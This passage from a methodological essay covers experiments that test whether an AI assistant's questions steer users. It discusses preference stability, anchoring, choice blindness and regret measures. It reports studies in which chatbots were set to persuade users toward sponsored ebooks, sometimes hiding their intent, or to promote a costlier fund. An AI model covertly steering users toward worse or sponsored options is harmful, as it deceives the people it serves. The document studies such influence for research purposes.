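The two averages add up to the 16-point difference between the assistant that does both and the one that does neither. The interaction means that using the answers has a slightly larger effect when the assistant has just asked for them, perhaps because people trust a recommendation more if they can see their own words in it. It also means that asking has no single share of the 16 points, since it accounts for 6 if we add it first and 8 if we add it last.

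Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. The results in the table show a small interaction in percentage points but almost none in ratios. Asking alone multiplies the share of buyers by 1.2 (from 30% to 36%), and using the answers alone multiplies it by about 1.27. If these effects multiplied, we'd expect 45.6% with both, which is very close to the 46% in the table.

With 1,000 people in each cell, the 95% confidence interval is about 4 to 10 points for the average effect of asking, 6 to 12 for the average effect of using the answers, and −4 to 8 for the interaction. About 370 people per cell would give an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point average effect of asking, but the same chance of detecting the 2-point interaction would take about 18,000 per cell. Most experimenters will therefore have to settle for estimating the average effects.

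None of this shows whether the extra buyers got the right laptop. If the experimenter knows everyone's budget, it helps to split the results. Suppose half of the buyers have tight budgets and half have generous ones:

| | Tight budget | Generous budget | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither asked nor used | 36% | 24% | 30% |
| Asked only | 42% | 30% | 36% |
| Used only | 62% | 14% | 38% |
| Both | 70% | 22% | 46% |

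Using the answers alone moves people with tight budgets toward the cheaper laptop and people with larger budgets away from it, as good advice might. Asking alone moves both groups toward the cheaper laptop by 6 points. This pattern would be a reason to worry about the question but keep using the answers to tailor advice. In a real experiment, the two effects might look more alike, since a question about budget can also remind people with little money to be careful.

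### Trials that fill some of the cells

A large Swedish trial included three of the four cells. *Electronic Screening for Alcohol Use and Brief Intervention by Email* (Bendtsen, 2019) reanalyzes its results. Researchers randomly divided 14,910 university students into three groups before contacting any of them. The first group was invited by email to answer ten questions about their drinking and receive personal feedback. The second was invited by email to answer the same questions, but the page that followed only thanked them and linked to general information. The third got no email. Three months later, all three groups received a lifestyle survey that didn't mention the earlier questions.

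In that survey, 48.3% of the students who got no email were risky drinkers, compared with 46.0% of those invited to answer questions and 44.6% of those also offered feedback. The questions seem to have reduced risky drinking at least as much as the feedback did, as the question-behavior effect would predict. But both intervals include zero, running from about −5 to 0.5 points for the questions alone and from about −4 to 1 for adding feedback. Only about a third of the students invited to answer the first questions did so, which would dilute any effect, and barely half of all the students answered the later survey.

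The missing fourth group would have received personal feedback without answering any questions. A university can't give such feedback unless it already knows how much each student drinks. Without this group, the trial can't show whether feedback works better on people who have just described their drinking.

Other researchers question everyone and vary only what happens to the answers. In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, Tix (2024) had 65 people request documents such as letters and emails and answer three questions about each. Each person then compared a draft that used the answers with one that didn't. They preferred the draft that used the answers in 41 cases and the other draft in 25, and had no preference in 5.

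This comparison holds the asking constant, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the answers. The model was also told to include "creative original insights" in the draft that used the answers, and got no such instruction for the other draft. The questions may also have affected how participants judged the drafts, since 74% agreed that the questions had made them think about their request in new ways. If a question about tone made someone care about tone, a draft that ignored it would then look worse to them. Testing for this would require other people to compare the same two drafts without having answered any questions.

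Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss their relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Everyone had first answered a long survey about their lives, which the researchers presented as an eligibility check. Only one arm's model had a summary of the answers. After the first conversation, people in that arm reported being 0.41 standard deviations less inclined to take the model's advice than people whose model had no information about them. The gap narrowed over the following days. At the end, the two arms were about equally likely to accept impossible suggestions from the AI in a test of over-reliance.

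The drop suggests that using people's answers does not always make them more willing to accept advice, but a third arm casts doubt on whether the answers caused the drop. The model in that arm was supposed to remember earlier conversations. On the first day there were none, yet people were still less inclined to take its advice than people in the control arm, by 0.35 standard deviations. Both models had instructions to personalize their replies, which the control model lacked, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that these instructions may explain the difference. To isolate the effect of the answers, an experimenter should give every arm the same instructions and vary only the information.

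### Using answers without asking for them

In the condition where the assistant uses answers it hasn't asked for, those answers must come from an earlier source. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people who had rated AI responses two years before. They trained one model on each person's own ratings and another on everyone's pooled ratings. In blind conversations, people preferred both to a generic model, but the one trained on their own ratings did only slightly better than the pooled one.

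Old answers can be unreliable. Suppose the assistant in the laptop experiment uses two-year-old budgets when it doesn't ask and fresh ones when it does. The difference between 38% and 46% would then include the benefit of better information as well as the effect of asking. To avoid this, the experimenter could use the old answers in both cells and discard the new ones, but anyone whose budget had changed would get a recommendation that contradicted what they had just said.

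If the earlier source is a survey, the design estimates only the effect of being asked again. People may also dislike a recommendation based on information they don't remember giving. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study viewed systems that ask for preferences more favorably than systems that infer them from chat history or demographics. In the laptop experiment, this dislike would lower the 38% and make asking look more influential than it is.

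Zheng and colleagues' setup suggests a way to do without an earlier source. In the arm without questions, chance determined whether each paragraph matched the person's taste. If the researchers had asked about people's tastes at the end, they could have compared paragraphs that happened to match with paragraphs that didn't. The matching paragraphs would stand in for recommendations based on people's tastes but made without asking about them. But people asked at the end may name whichever option they have just read about.

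### Asking and then ignoring the answers

The opposite cell, "asked only", is easy to build, but its results can also reflect how users react to being ignored. If a user says they have $500 to spend and the assistant recommends a laptop for $1,400, they may conclude that it wasn't listening and reject its advice. If such reactions lowered the share who buy the cheaper laptop in this cell from 36% to 31%, the effect of asking without using the answers would appear to be 1 point instead of 6, and the interaction would appear to be 7 points instead of 2.

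One remedy is to give people a different reason for the questions, as Akbulut and colleagues did with their eligibility check. People who believe that a survey only decides whether they can take part won't expect the assistant to know what they said. But it's hard to think of another purpose for a clarifying question that an assistant asks in the middle of a conversation. Another remedy is to give a complete answer that suits everyone. In *Evaluation of a web-based, tailored intervention to encourage help-seeking*, people in the untailored groups reported their symptoms and risk factors for lung cancer and then read about all the symptoms and risk factors, whichever they had reported. An assistant could similarly describe both laptops and say whom each one suits. That wouldn't contradict anyone's answers, but it gives people more to read and leaves more of the decision to them, so the "not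 asked, not used" cell should get the same text.

People can respond to the belief that something was tailored to their answers, even when it wasn't. In *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect* (Sandra, Olson and colleagues, 2023), 85 people took the same sham genetic and skin tests and then tried a sham machine for relieving pain. Some heard that the experimenter had adjusted the machine to their results. With the machine on, their ratings of pain intensity fell by 11%, compared with 3% for the others. Pain ratings are different from purchases, but saying "based on what you told me" might similarly increase the effect of a recommendation that the assistant would have made to anyone. An experimenter should therefore keep that phrase the same in both cells in which the assistant asks questions, or randomize it separately.

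Keeping the phrase when the assistant has ignored the answers means lying to people. *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014) describes a comparable deception by the dating site OkCupid, which told pairs that its algorithm rated as poor matches that they were excellent ones, and told some good matches that they were bad. According to Refinery29 (2014), the chance that a first message led to a conversation was 17% for bad matches labeled as good and 16% for good matches labeled as bad. The label seems to have mattered about as much as the match. However, a conversation meant only four messages, and people may exchange that many because they trust the site.

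OkCupid told the users their correct match percentages afterward. Some readers still objected, and one wrote that she had turned men down because she believed the numbers. Sandra and colleagues also told their participants the truth after the study, but those participants had agreed to take part and risked little. Even so, the researchers had to exclude 12 of the 106 people recruited for the main experiment because they brought up the placebo effect themselves.

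Researchers can avoid the lie by stating in the consent form that some versions of the assistant don't use the answers, without revealing which version each person has. But people in every arm will then be less sure that their answers count, and may answer more carelessly than ordinary customers would.

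## Asking again later to test whether a preference is stable

Asking people again later can show whether a question's influence lasts, provided the experimenter randomized the original questions. One person's answers aren't enough. Suppose an assistant asks someone how much they would pay for a laptop, and they pick the cheaper of two models. If they see the same two laptops two weeks later, picking the expensive one wouldn't prove that the question had steered them and its effect had worn off, nor would picking the cheaper one again prove that they had wanted it all along.

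### Measuring stability

Test-retest stability is how often a person gives the same answer to the same item on separate occasions. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of people whose two answers match, but it can mislead when most people choose the same option. In this invented example, 100 people choose between two laptops and between two chargers, and then do both again two weeks later:

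| | Laptops | Chargers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose A both times | 42 | 82 |
| Chose A, then B | 8 | 8 |
| Chose B, then A | 8 | 8 |
| Chose B both times | 42 | 2 |
| Percentage agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.11 |

Sixteen people switch in each case. But if everyone picked a charger at random on each occasion, with a 90% chance of picking A, 82% of people would still match by luck (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

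kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the chargers, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. For the laptops, chance would produce only 50% agreement, so kappa is 0.68. Kappa is low for the chargers because only 2 of the 10 people who first chose B chose it again.

When people give ratings, researchers often measure stability by correlating the first ratings with the second. The correlation measures whether people keep their places relative to one another, so it misses any change that everyone shares. If every user rates the cheaper laptop 10 points higher the second time, the correlation is 1 even though every rating changed.

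### How much people vary without any steering

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested how stable moral choices are by putting the same choices to people in ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and decided which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered so that people were less likely to recognize them. The two studies recruited 30 and 82 people, but many missed sessions, so the results come from the 19 and 52 who answered at least half the questions.

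Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched their most frequent answer. Someone who chose the same patient 8 times out of 10 was 80% stable. The score can't fall below 50%, and someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would average about 59%.

In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life and could work 20 hours a week afterward. The second would gain 20 years and could work 40 hours, but had spent less time on the waiting list and had no elderly dependents. Participants split 53% to 47%, and on average they departed from their own usual answer about 14% of the time. Across both studies, Boerstler and colleagues reported a rate of around 10 to 18% for controversial pairs.

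In the second study, stability was 99% or more for the uncontroversial pairs. But those pairs resemble the chargers, because more than 99% of all choices went to the same patient. Even two strangers would almost always have agreed.

If everyone departed from their usual choice 14% of the time, about a quarter of people would switch answers between two sessions. Two answers differ when exactly one of them is a departure, which happens 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24% of the time.

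Careless clicking probably explains little of this. The software in the second study asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual one. For the pair described above, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 seconds on their usual one. People's choices were less stable when their other answers suggested that they gave the two patients similar priority. Boerstler and colleagues point out that such a person may be indifferent. Someone who chooses one patient on Monday and the other on Thursday may have a settled view that both deserve the kidney equally.

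It is harder to tell whether people are changing their minds or just answering inconsistently. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar kidney study with up to five sessions, in which people changed their answers about 6 to 20% of the time. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and used a measure like kappa to check whether models from different sessions predicted the same choices.

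Of the 404 people analyzed, 147 were relatively stable on both measures. Over time, they tended to rely more on whichever feature of the patients mattered most to them. Another 153 were relatively unstable on both, and they kept changing how much importance they gave to different features. For 55 people, the models stayed fairly stable while the answers to repeated pairs did not, and for 49 the reverse was true.

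A person who relies on fewer features by the fifth session may have worked out what matters to them, or may be tired and taking a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and also need to know people's reasons. The sample may also be unusually conscientious, since only 132 of the 1,410 people who started the study validly completed all five sessions.

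### Sorting unstable answers

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a way to sort answers by how much of a preference lies behind them. They studied annotators, people who rate AI models' outputs or the prompts that users send, and whose ratings developers use to train models. Their taxonomy has four types of answer:

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference on the matter but answers anyway.
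- A constructed preference is one the person forms while answering.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a misread task.
- A genuine preference reflects the person's values or tastes, though it may still be weakly formed.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest four ways to check whether a person answers consistently: repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of presentation, and comparing answers to different items about the same value. In one dataset, an annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, someone gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, and zero to an equivalent request worded differently.

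The researchers classified 44 cases in which an annotator gave the same exchange two ratings at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, 4 to artifacts and 1 to a genuine but unsettled preference. The researchers picked these cases for their inconsistency, so the shares don't describe ratings in general. Classifying the cases also required judging whether an exchange gave people anything to have a preference about.

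Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight. That may be sensible for training a model on people's values, but it would be a mistake in a steering experiment. A question can steer people who had no preference beforehand, as it probably did in the poetry experiments. Excluding people based on their answers after the questions could also make the arms differ in more than the questions they got.

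Consistency is a limited test because a person can misunderstand a question the same way each time. Ghafouri and colleagues note that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give very stable ratings of the wrong thing. Similarly, a laptop buyer who thinks "powerful" refers to battery life may consistently say yes to "Do you need a powerful laptop?" and keep getting bad recommendations.

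### Why a changed answer doesn't show steering

Suppose 1,000 people choose a laptop after talking to an assistant, and 240 choose differently two weeks later. If laptop choices are as variable as the closest kidney choices, we'd expect roughly that many switches even if the assistant had no influence. In that case, a researcher who counted each switch as steering would wrongly report 240 cases.

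People can also be inconsistent within minutes. In an experiment by Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then rated each face separately, typically about six minutes later. Even for pairs the experimenters had not interfered with, participants gave the rejected face the higher rating 14.6% of the time.

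Measuring preferences before and after a choice can also make it look as if the choice changed them when it didn't. Suppose people rate two laptops, choose one, and rate both again. Among those who first rated the laptops equally, the chosen one now scores higher. But some of these people slightly preferred one laptop from the start and rated the two equally by chance. They are likely to choose the laptop they preferred and to rate it higher the second time, so a gap can appear even if nobody's preference changed.

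*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a methodological review, describes a remedy that other researchers have tried with children. The children choose between objects without knowing what they are, so their choices can't reflect what they already liked. Randomizing an assistant's questions solves the problem similarly, because the question a user gets doesn't depend on the user's tastes.

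### Why a lasting answer doesn't rule steering out

A preference can be stable because an earlier influence fixed it. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003), students' social security numbers affected how much they offered for wine, but they still offered more for the better bottle. The title names this pattern: an arbitrary starting point determines the general level of people's valuations, but the valuations still fit together sensibly.

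They then tested whether experience would correct the effect of the starting point. A group of 132 people listened to an unpleasant 30-second noise through headphones. Some considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, others considered the same question for 50 cents, and the rest got no such question. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. They did this nine times, with real money at stake.

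People who had considered 50 cents asked for 59.6 cents on average, compared with 39.8 cents for those who had considered 10 cents. All the groups wanted more for longer noises, and the gap showed no sign of closing over the nine rounds.

In another experiment, 44 students heard three different noises and considered a suggested payment for each before naming their own price. The suggested payments rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents for half the students and fell from 90 to 50 to 10 for the rest. By the third noise, everyone had considered the same three amounts, but the group that started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents, and the group that started at 10 asked for 45. If the latest amount had mattered most, the group that started at 10 would have asked for more, because it had just considered 90. If an assistant's questions work like this, the first price it mentions could matter more than later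 ones.

These experiments each took about 25 minutes, so they can't show whether the influence lasts for weeks. Yoon and Fong (2019), in *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, followed people for longer and found that the effect of a random price weakened but did not disappear. Other evidence suggests that the initial effect is often weaker. A meta-analysis of 53 studies by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early studies. And when Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, asked people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at an obviously random price, the price did not affect their valuations, even with a large sample.

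Choice blindness provides more direct evidence that an experimenter can create a lasting preference. In these experiments, people make a choice, the experimenter secretly swaps it for another, and many people then accept the swapped choice as their own and even give reasons for it. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, had 140 people rate their agreement with political statements on a tablet. The tablet then showed each person four of their answers, two of which it had secretly moved to the opposite side of the scale. People could correct any answer, but they accepted 52% of the false ones. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later and once more after about a week:

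| | On the opposite side minutes later | On the opposite side a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the tablet left alone | 11% | 12% |
| False answers that people corrected | 10% | 10% |
| False answers that people accepted | 73% | 41% |

The people who accepted a false answer had been less confident of their original one, so they might have changed their minds more than others anyway. The fair comparison combines accepted and corrected answers, because chance determined which answers the tablet moved. In that comparison, about 26% of the moved answers were on the opposite side a week later, compared with 12% of the untouched answers. The average shift toward the false answer, beyond any shift in the untouched answers, was 12.8 points on a 100-point scale at first and 4.6 a week later. Strandberg and colleagues replicated their findings with another 232 people.

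A researcher who saw only the two later ratings would have counted many of these people as stable because their answers matched a week apart, even though a tablet had introduced those answers.

This kind of influence doesn't always last. In the experiment by Taya and colleagues, the software sometimes showed people the face they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. That day, people rated the face they had really chosen 0.38 standard deviations above the other after a swap, compared with 0.91 when they had explained their real choice. About two weeks later, the gaps were 0.55 and 0.58, so the effect had apparently gone. Only 25 people did the follow-up, so the study could have missed a small lasting effect. People may also care less about strangers' faces than about politics, or have less reason to think about them again.

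An assistant could accidentally produce something like a swap if it misstates an earlier answer, such as by saying "So you want a light laptop" to someone who had asked for a powerful one, and the user may not object. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI responses, and the experimenters swapped their choices in 200 trials. Even participants who later described the swapping had missed most of the swaps in their own trials.

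### Randomizing first, then asking everyone the same thing

A researcher can avoid both mistakes by comparing arms at the second session instead of looking for individuals who switched. The experimenter randomizes the assistant's questions at the first session. At the second, everyone faces the same neutral choice, such as the two laptops side by side with identical kinds of description, in random order and with no assistant. Here are invented results with 500 people in each arm:

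| Question at the first session | Chose the cheaper laptop right away | Chose it two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| "How much would you pay?" | 60% | 53% |
| "What will you use it for?" | 40% | 43% |
| None | 42% | 43% |

The first two arms differ by 20 points at first and by 10 points two weeks later (95% confidence interval about 4 to 16). Ordinary inconsistency can't explain that, because it affects every arm. Comparison with the arm that had no question suggests that the price question had most of the influence, and that some of it lasted.

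Even if the difference were zero at the later session, the question would still have steered people at the first. Someone who bought a laptop because of a question has spent the money, even if they would choose differently now. They may or may not regret the purchase.

Chan and colleagues' study of false memories used this design when it gave every arm the same memory test a week later. The comparison would have been much less informative if each arm had repeated its original questions. Suppose the effect of "How much would you pay?" disappears within an hour. Asking it again two weeks later may still produce the same 20-point difference, and people's choices will look stable because the same influence acted on them twice. To measure both effects, an experimenter can randomize the question again at the second session. Comparing people by their original question then shows how much of the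 first effect lasted, and comparing them by their latest question shows the new effect.

The neutral choice has to be the same for everyone, and it shouldn't be so one-sided that it hides the difference between the arms. For example, a page headed "Save $900 today" might lead nearly everyone in all three arms to choose the cheaper laptop. The choice doesn't have to be free of all influence, which may be impossible if people construct preferences as they answer.

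The later choice should also resemble the decision the researcher cares about. After one of the noise experiments, Ariely and colleagues had people rank the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or discovering they had bought spoiled milk. Arbitrary numbers had changed how much people wanted to be paid but made no detectable difference to the ranking. A follow-up that used only the ranking would have missed the effect on payment.

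Buying something at the first session can also make a preference look more stable than it is. After two weeks, more people in the first arm own the cheaper laptop, and they may choose it again because they've grown used to it. The question still caused the difference, but through the purchase rather than through a preference that lasted by itself. To separate these two explanations, the experimenter can randomly assign some people to answer the assistant's questions but buy nothing until the second session.

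People who don't return can also undo the benefit of randomization. If the question about price annoys people who like expensive laptops, and they skip the second session, the cheaper laptop will look more popular in that arm than it is. The experimenter should report how many people in each arm came back and work out how much the missing people would have to differ from those who returned to change the conclusion.

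### How noise hides an effect

Random inconsistency doesn't favor either arm, but it makes a real difference harder to see. Suppose a share p of an arm usually prefers the cheaper laptop, and each person picks against their usual preference with probability q. The share who pick the cheaper laptop is then:

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = q + (1 − 2q)p

The difference between two arms therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2q. If q is 14%, as in the closest kidney choices, that factor is 0.72:

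| | No noise | 14% of choices flip |
|---|---|---|
| First arm | 55% | 53.6% |
| Second arm | 45% | 46.4% |
| Difference | 10 points | 7.2 points |
| People needed per arm | about 390 | about 750 |

The last row uses the same formula as before, with the chance of detecting the difference set at 80%. A fairly ordinary amount of inconsistency nearly doubles the required size of the experiment.

Dividing 7.2 by 0.72 recovers the 10-point difference in what people usually prefer. But if buyers are just as inconsistent in the shop, the difference in what they buy is 7.2 points, which may be more useful to know.

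The correction also assumes that the questions don't affect how consistent people are. Suppose 70% of each arm usually prefer the cheaper laptop, but one arm's question makes people think harder and cuts the rate of flips from 14% to 5%. Then 68% of that arm will pick the cheaper laptop, compared with 64.4% of the other. The question has changed what some people choose without changing anyone's usual preference.

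Researchers can reduce the noise by offering the neutral choice on three different days and counting whichever laptop each person picks most often. If the flips are independent, this lowers the error rate from 14% to about 5%, and the 10-point difference appears as 8.9 points. The required sample falls to about 490 per arm. But people may remember their earlier picks and repeat them, and the extra answers would then add less information than independent ones.

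Noise may also be worst among people with weak preferences, who are the easiest to steer. Boerstler and colleagues found the most inconsistency where people seemed to give the two patients similar priority. If the people whose usual preference the question changed answer against it 30% of the time, a true difference of 10 percentage points will appear as only 4, which would take about 2,450 people in each arm to detect.

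## Measuring regret after the choice

If an assistant's questions led people to buy the wrong laptop, some of them may have noticed after a month of use. They may have found that the keyboard hurts their wrists, or that a friend's cheaper model does everything they need. Researchers can look for this by measuring decision regret, a person's later judgment that the choice was a mistake. People can report regret in a survey or show it by reversing the choice.

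Regret is easy to confuse with other reactions, such as disappointment. Suppose a buyer's laptop breaks after a month. She feels regret if she thinks she should have bought a different model, and disappointment if she only thinks that this model usually lasts longer. *Once bitten, twice shy* explains the difference by what people compare their outcome with: a better result from another choice for regret, and a better result from the same choice for disappointment.

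She can also be dissatisfied without regret if she dislikes the laptop but thinks every other model she could afford is worse. She can be angry that the assistant pushed her toward an expensive model but still think it was the right one. Regret involves blaming oneself, according to *Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making*, whereas here she blames the assistant. Answers to a survey question such as "How happy are you with your purchase?" could reflect any of the four reactions.

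### The Decision Regret Scale

Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003) developed a short questionnaire for patients, which they tested in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*. It has five statements, and people rate each from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* sets out the scoring: subtract 1 from each answer, multiply by 25, reverse the two statements that express regret or harm, and average the results. A laptop buyer might answer like this:

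| Statement, in short | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | 2 (agree) | 25 |
| I regret the choice | 4 (disagree) | 25 |
| I would choose the same again | 3 (neutral) | 50 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | 5 (strongly disagree) | 0 |
| It was a wise decision | 2 (agree) | 25 |

Her score is 25 out of 100. The scale has no standard cutoff, but researchers commonly treat scores above 25 as an important level of regret, according to *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*. If this buyer had moved one answer by one step, her score could have risen above 25, so comparing average scores is usually better than counting the people above a cutoff.

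Brehaut and colleagues tried the scale on four groups of patients who had made different decisions. Patients who had changed their decision scored much higher than those who hadn't, as we'd expect if the scale measures regret. But people with higher scores also tended to be less satisfied with their decision (correlations from −0.40 to −0.60), and someone who was simply unlucky may agree that a choice did them harm.

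The scale is easy to adapt to shopping because the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Decision Regret Scale* page allows researchers to name the specific decision, though they can't otherwise alter the wording. They should still check that it works with their own participants, for example by calculating Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people's answers to the five statements are strongly correlated. Alpha was 0.81 to 0.92 in the original groups but only 0.40 among the patients in *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy*. With an alpha that low, the total score is a poor measure of regret.

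### Returns, cancellations and swaps

People who regret something often want to undo it, as *Past and future regret and missed opportunities* notes, so researchers can also look at returns and cancellations, which a shop records even for customers who ignore surveys. What the customer does next helps to separate regret from disappointment. Someone who exchanges a faulty laptop for an identical one probably doesn't regret the choice, while someone who exchanges a working laptop for another model probably does.

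Return and cancellation records miss mild regret, because returning a laptop takes effort. They also miss people who forget to cancel a subscription or find out too late that they could have canceled.

An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by offering everyone the same chance to reverse their choice. For example, two weeks after the purchase, each buyer could swap their laptop for the other model and pay or receive the difference in price. Without that adjustment, people with the cheaper laptop would have a reason to swap even if they had no regrets. The experimenter can also charge a randomly chosen fee for swapping. If 10% of buyers swap when it's free and 4% swap when the fee is $30, about 4% want the other laptop enough to pay $30 to swap.

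### Keeping a book or taking a dollar

The ebook experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, gave participants a paid chance to reverse their choice. In early 2026, 2,012 regular ebook readers each chose a book from a catalog of 5,495. The software randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the titles people saw. Some participants used a search page that listed sponsored books first. Others talked to a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, or to one instructed to persuade them to pick a sponsored book.

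In a second experiment a few weeks later, the persuading chatbot either came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels or had instructions to hide its intent. After choosing, everyone could keep the book or take $1 instead. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again:

| Arm | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book | Change after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
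| Search page | 22.4% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Persuading chatbot with labels | 55.5% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Persuading chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

The persuading chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar did not differ significantly between any two arms. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot convinced people rather than just pressuring them, since people who felt only pressure would have taken the dollar.

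The result fits that explanation, but the test was weak because it compared the chosen book with a dollar, not with the book the person would otherwise have chosen. If the chatbot talked a reader out of a book worth $5 to her and into one worth $2, she would keep either book rather than take the dollar, so the offer wouldn't reveal her loss. About two-thirds of participants took the dollar, and many of them might have done so whichever book they had picked.

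The results also don't rule out some regret. People in the persuading arm kept the book 4.6 percentage points more often than those in the search arm, with an interval from −4.7 to 13.8 after correcting for multiple comparisons. The chatbot led about 39 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book. If it affected keeping only among those people, their keep rate could have fallen by 12 points, lowering the arm's rate by 4.7 points, which is just inside the interval. People also decided whether to keep the book within minutes, before they could have read much of it, so their decisions reflected what they expected to enjoy.

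The experiment tested persuasion and did not vary the chatbot's questions. Experimenters can still use its measure to test questions, because the offer comes after the choice and is identical in every arm. They could randomize whether the chatbot opens with "What did you last enjoy?" or "Do you want something everyone is talking about?" Letting people swap their book for another from the catalog, as well as for cash, would be more informative.

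### When one option is worse for everyone

Sometimes researchers can tell that a choice was a mistake without asking the person about it. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) created such a choice in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Participants decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, and then picked one of two funds that tracked the same made-up index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end. Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% at the end. If someone invests x each time, the final value is:

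(x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index

The growth is the same for both funds, so only the fees matter. For someone who invests 45, the first two factors multiply to 39.1 for A and 37.8 for B, so A is better however the index performs. For someone who invests 100, they come to 89.2 and 91.2, so B is better. People committed to an amount before they saw the exact fees, so the right answer was fixed before they got any advice.

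Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. A chatbot then promoted a randomly chosen fund to participants, who weren't told that it would. When it promoted the better fund, 87.2% chose correctly, but when it promoted the worse one, only 34.4% did. That drop of 29 percentage points from the no-advice rate measures harm without relying on anyone's feelings. Many of the people steered to the worse fund might never have felt regret, since the fees imply an average loss of only about 6 pence for someone who invested the full amount in it.

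Laptops rarely have such a clear ranking, since one buyer wants a light model and another a powerful one. An experimenter could create a clear ranking between two options by listing the same laptop twice, with the same delivery and warranty, at prices $60 apart. If one set of questions leads more people to choose the expensive listing, it has led them to pay $60 more for the same laptop. But this test can't show whether the questions led people to a laptop that was too heavy for them.

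### Following people for several weeks

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tracked people for longer in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly assigned control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

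About 95% of participants came back, which limits how much the missing people could affect the result, and there was no sign that the rate differed between groups. Even if everyone missing from the first group had ignored the advice and everyone missing from the control group had followed it, the gap would still be about 10 points.

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those in the control arm, but this effect didn't last. At the follow-up, the difference on a combined well-being score was −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04).

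None of this shows whether people made good decisions. The outcomes were self-reported, and the researchers list no measure of regret. Someone who quit a job on the chatbot's advice might regret it badly, but this would barely change an average that also reflects sleep, mood and physical symptoms. The two groups also received advice on different topics, so their decisions weren't comparable. A test of regret would need both groups to face the same kind of decision, such as whether to change jobs, after the assistant asked them different questions.

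People who followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher on a five-point scale than people who didn't. This difference doesn't show whether the advice was good, because people chose whether to follow it. The gap was just as large among those who had talked about hobbies.

### Does an absence of regret rule out steering?

A company might point out that customers who answered its assistant's questions regret their purchases no more than other customers do, and conclude that the questions don't steer anyone. Its argument would go like this:

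1. If the questions steer users, some users buy something they otherwise wouldn't have.
2. People who buy something they otherwise wouldn't have are more likely to regret it.
3. If regret is more common in one arm, a follow-up will show it.
4. The follow-up shows no such difference.
5. So the questions don't steer users.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of steering, but premise 2 is often false. A question about allergies may steer someone to a meal they enjoy more. People steered to something worse may not know what they missed. In Banchio and colleagues' model, Nora never regrets an answer, though she can fail to find the restaurant she would have liked best. *The Effect of Subjective Loss in Financial Risk Taking and Negative Emotion* cites research in which people felt more regret when the option they had passed up turned out better. A buyer who never learns about the other laptop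 has less to compare hers with, though she may still imagine something better.

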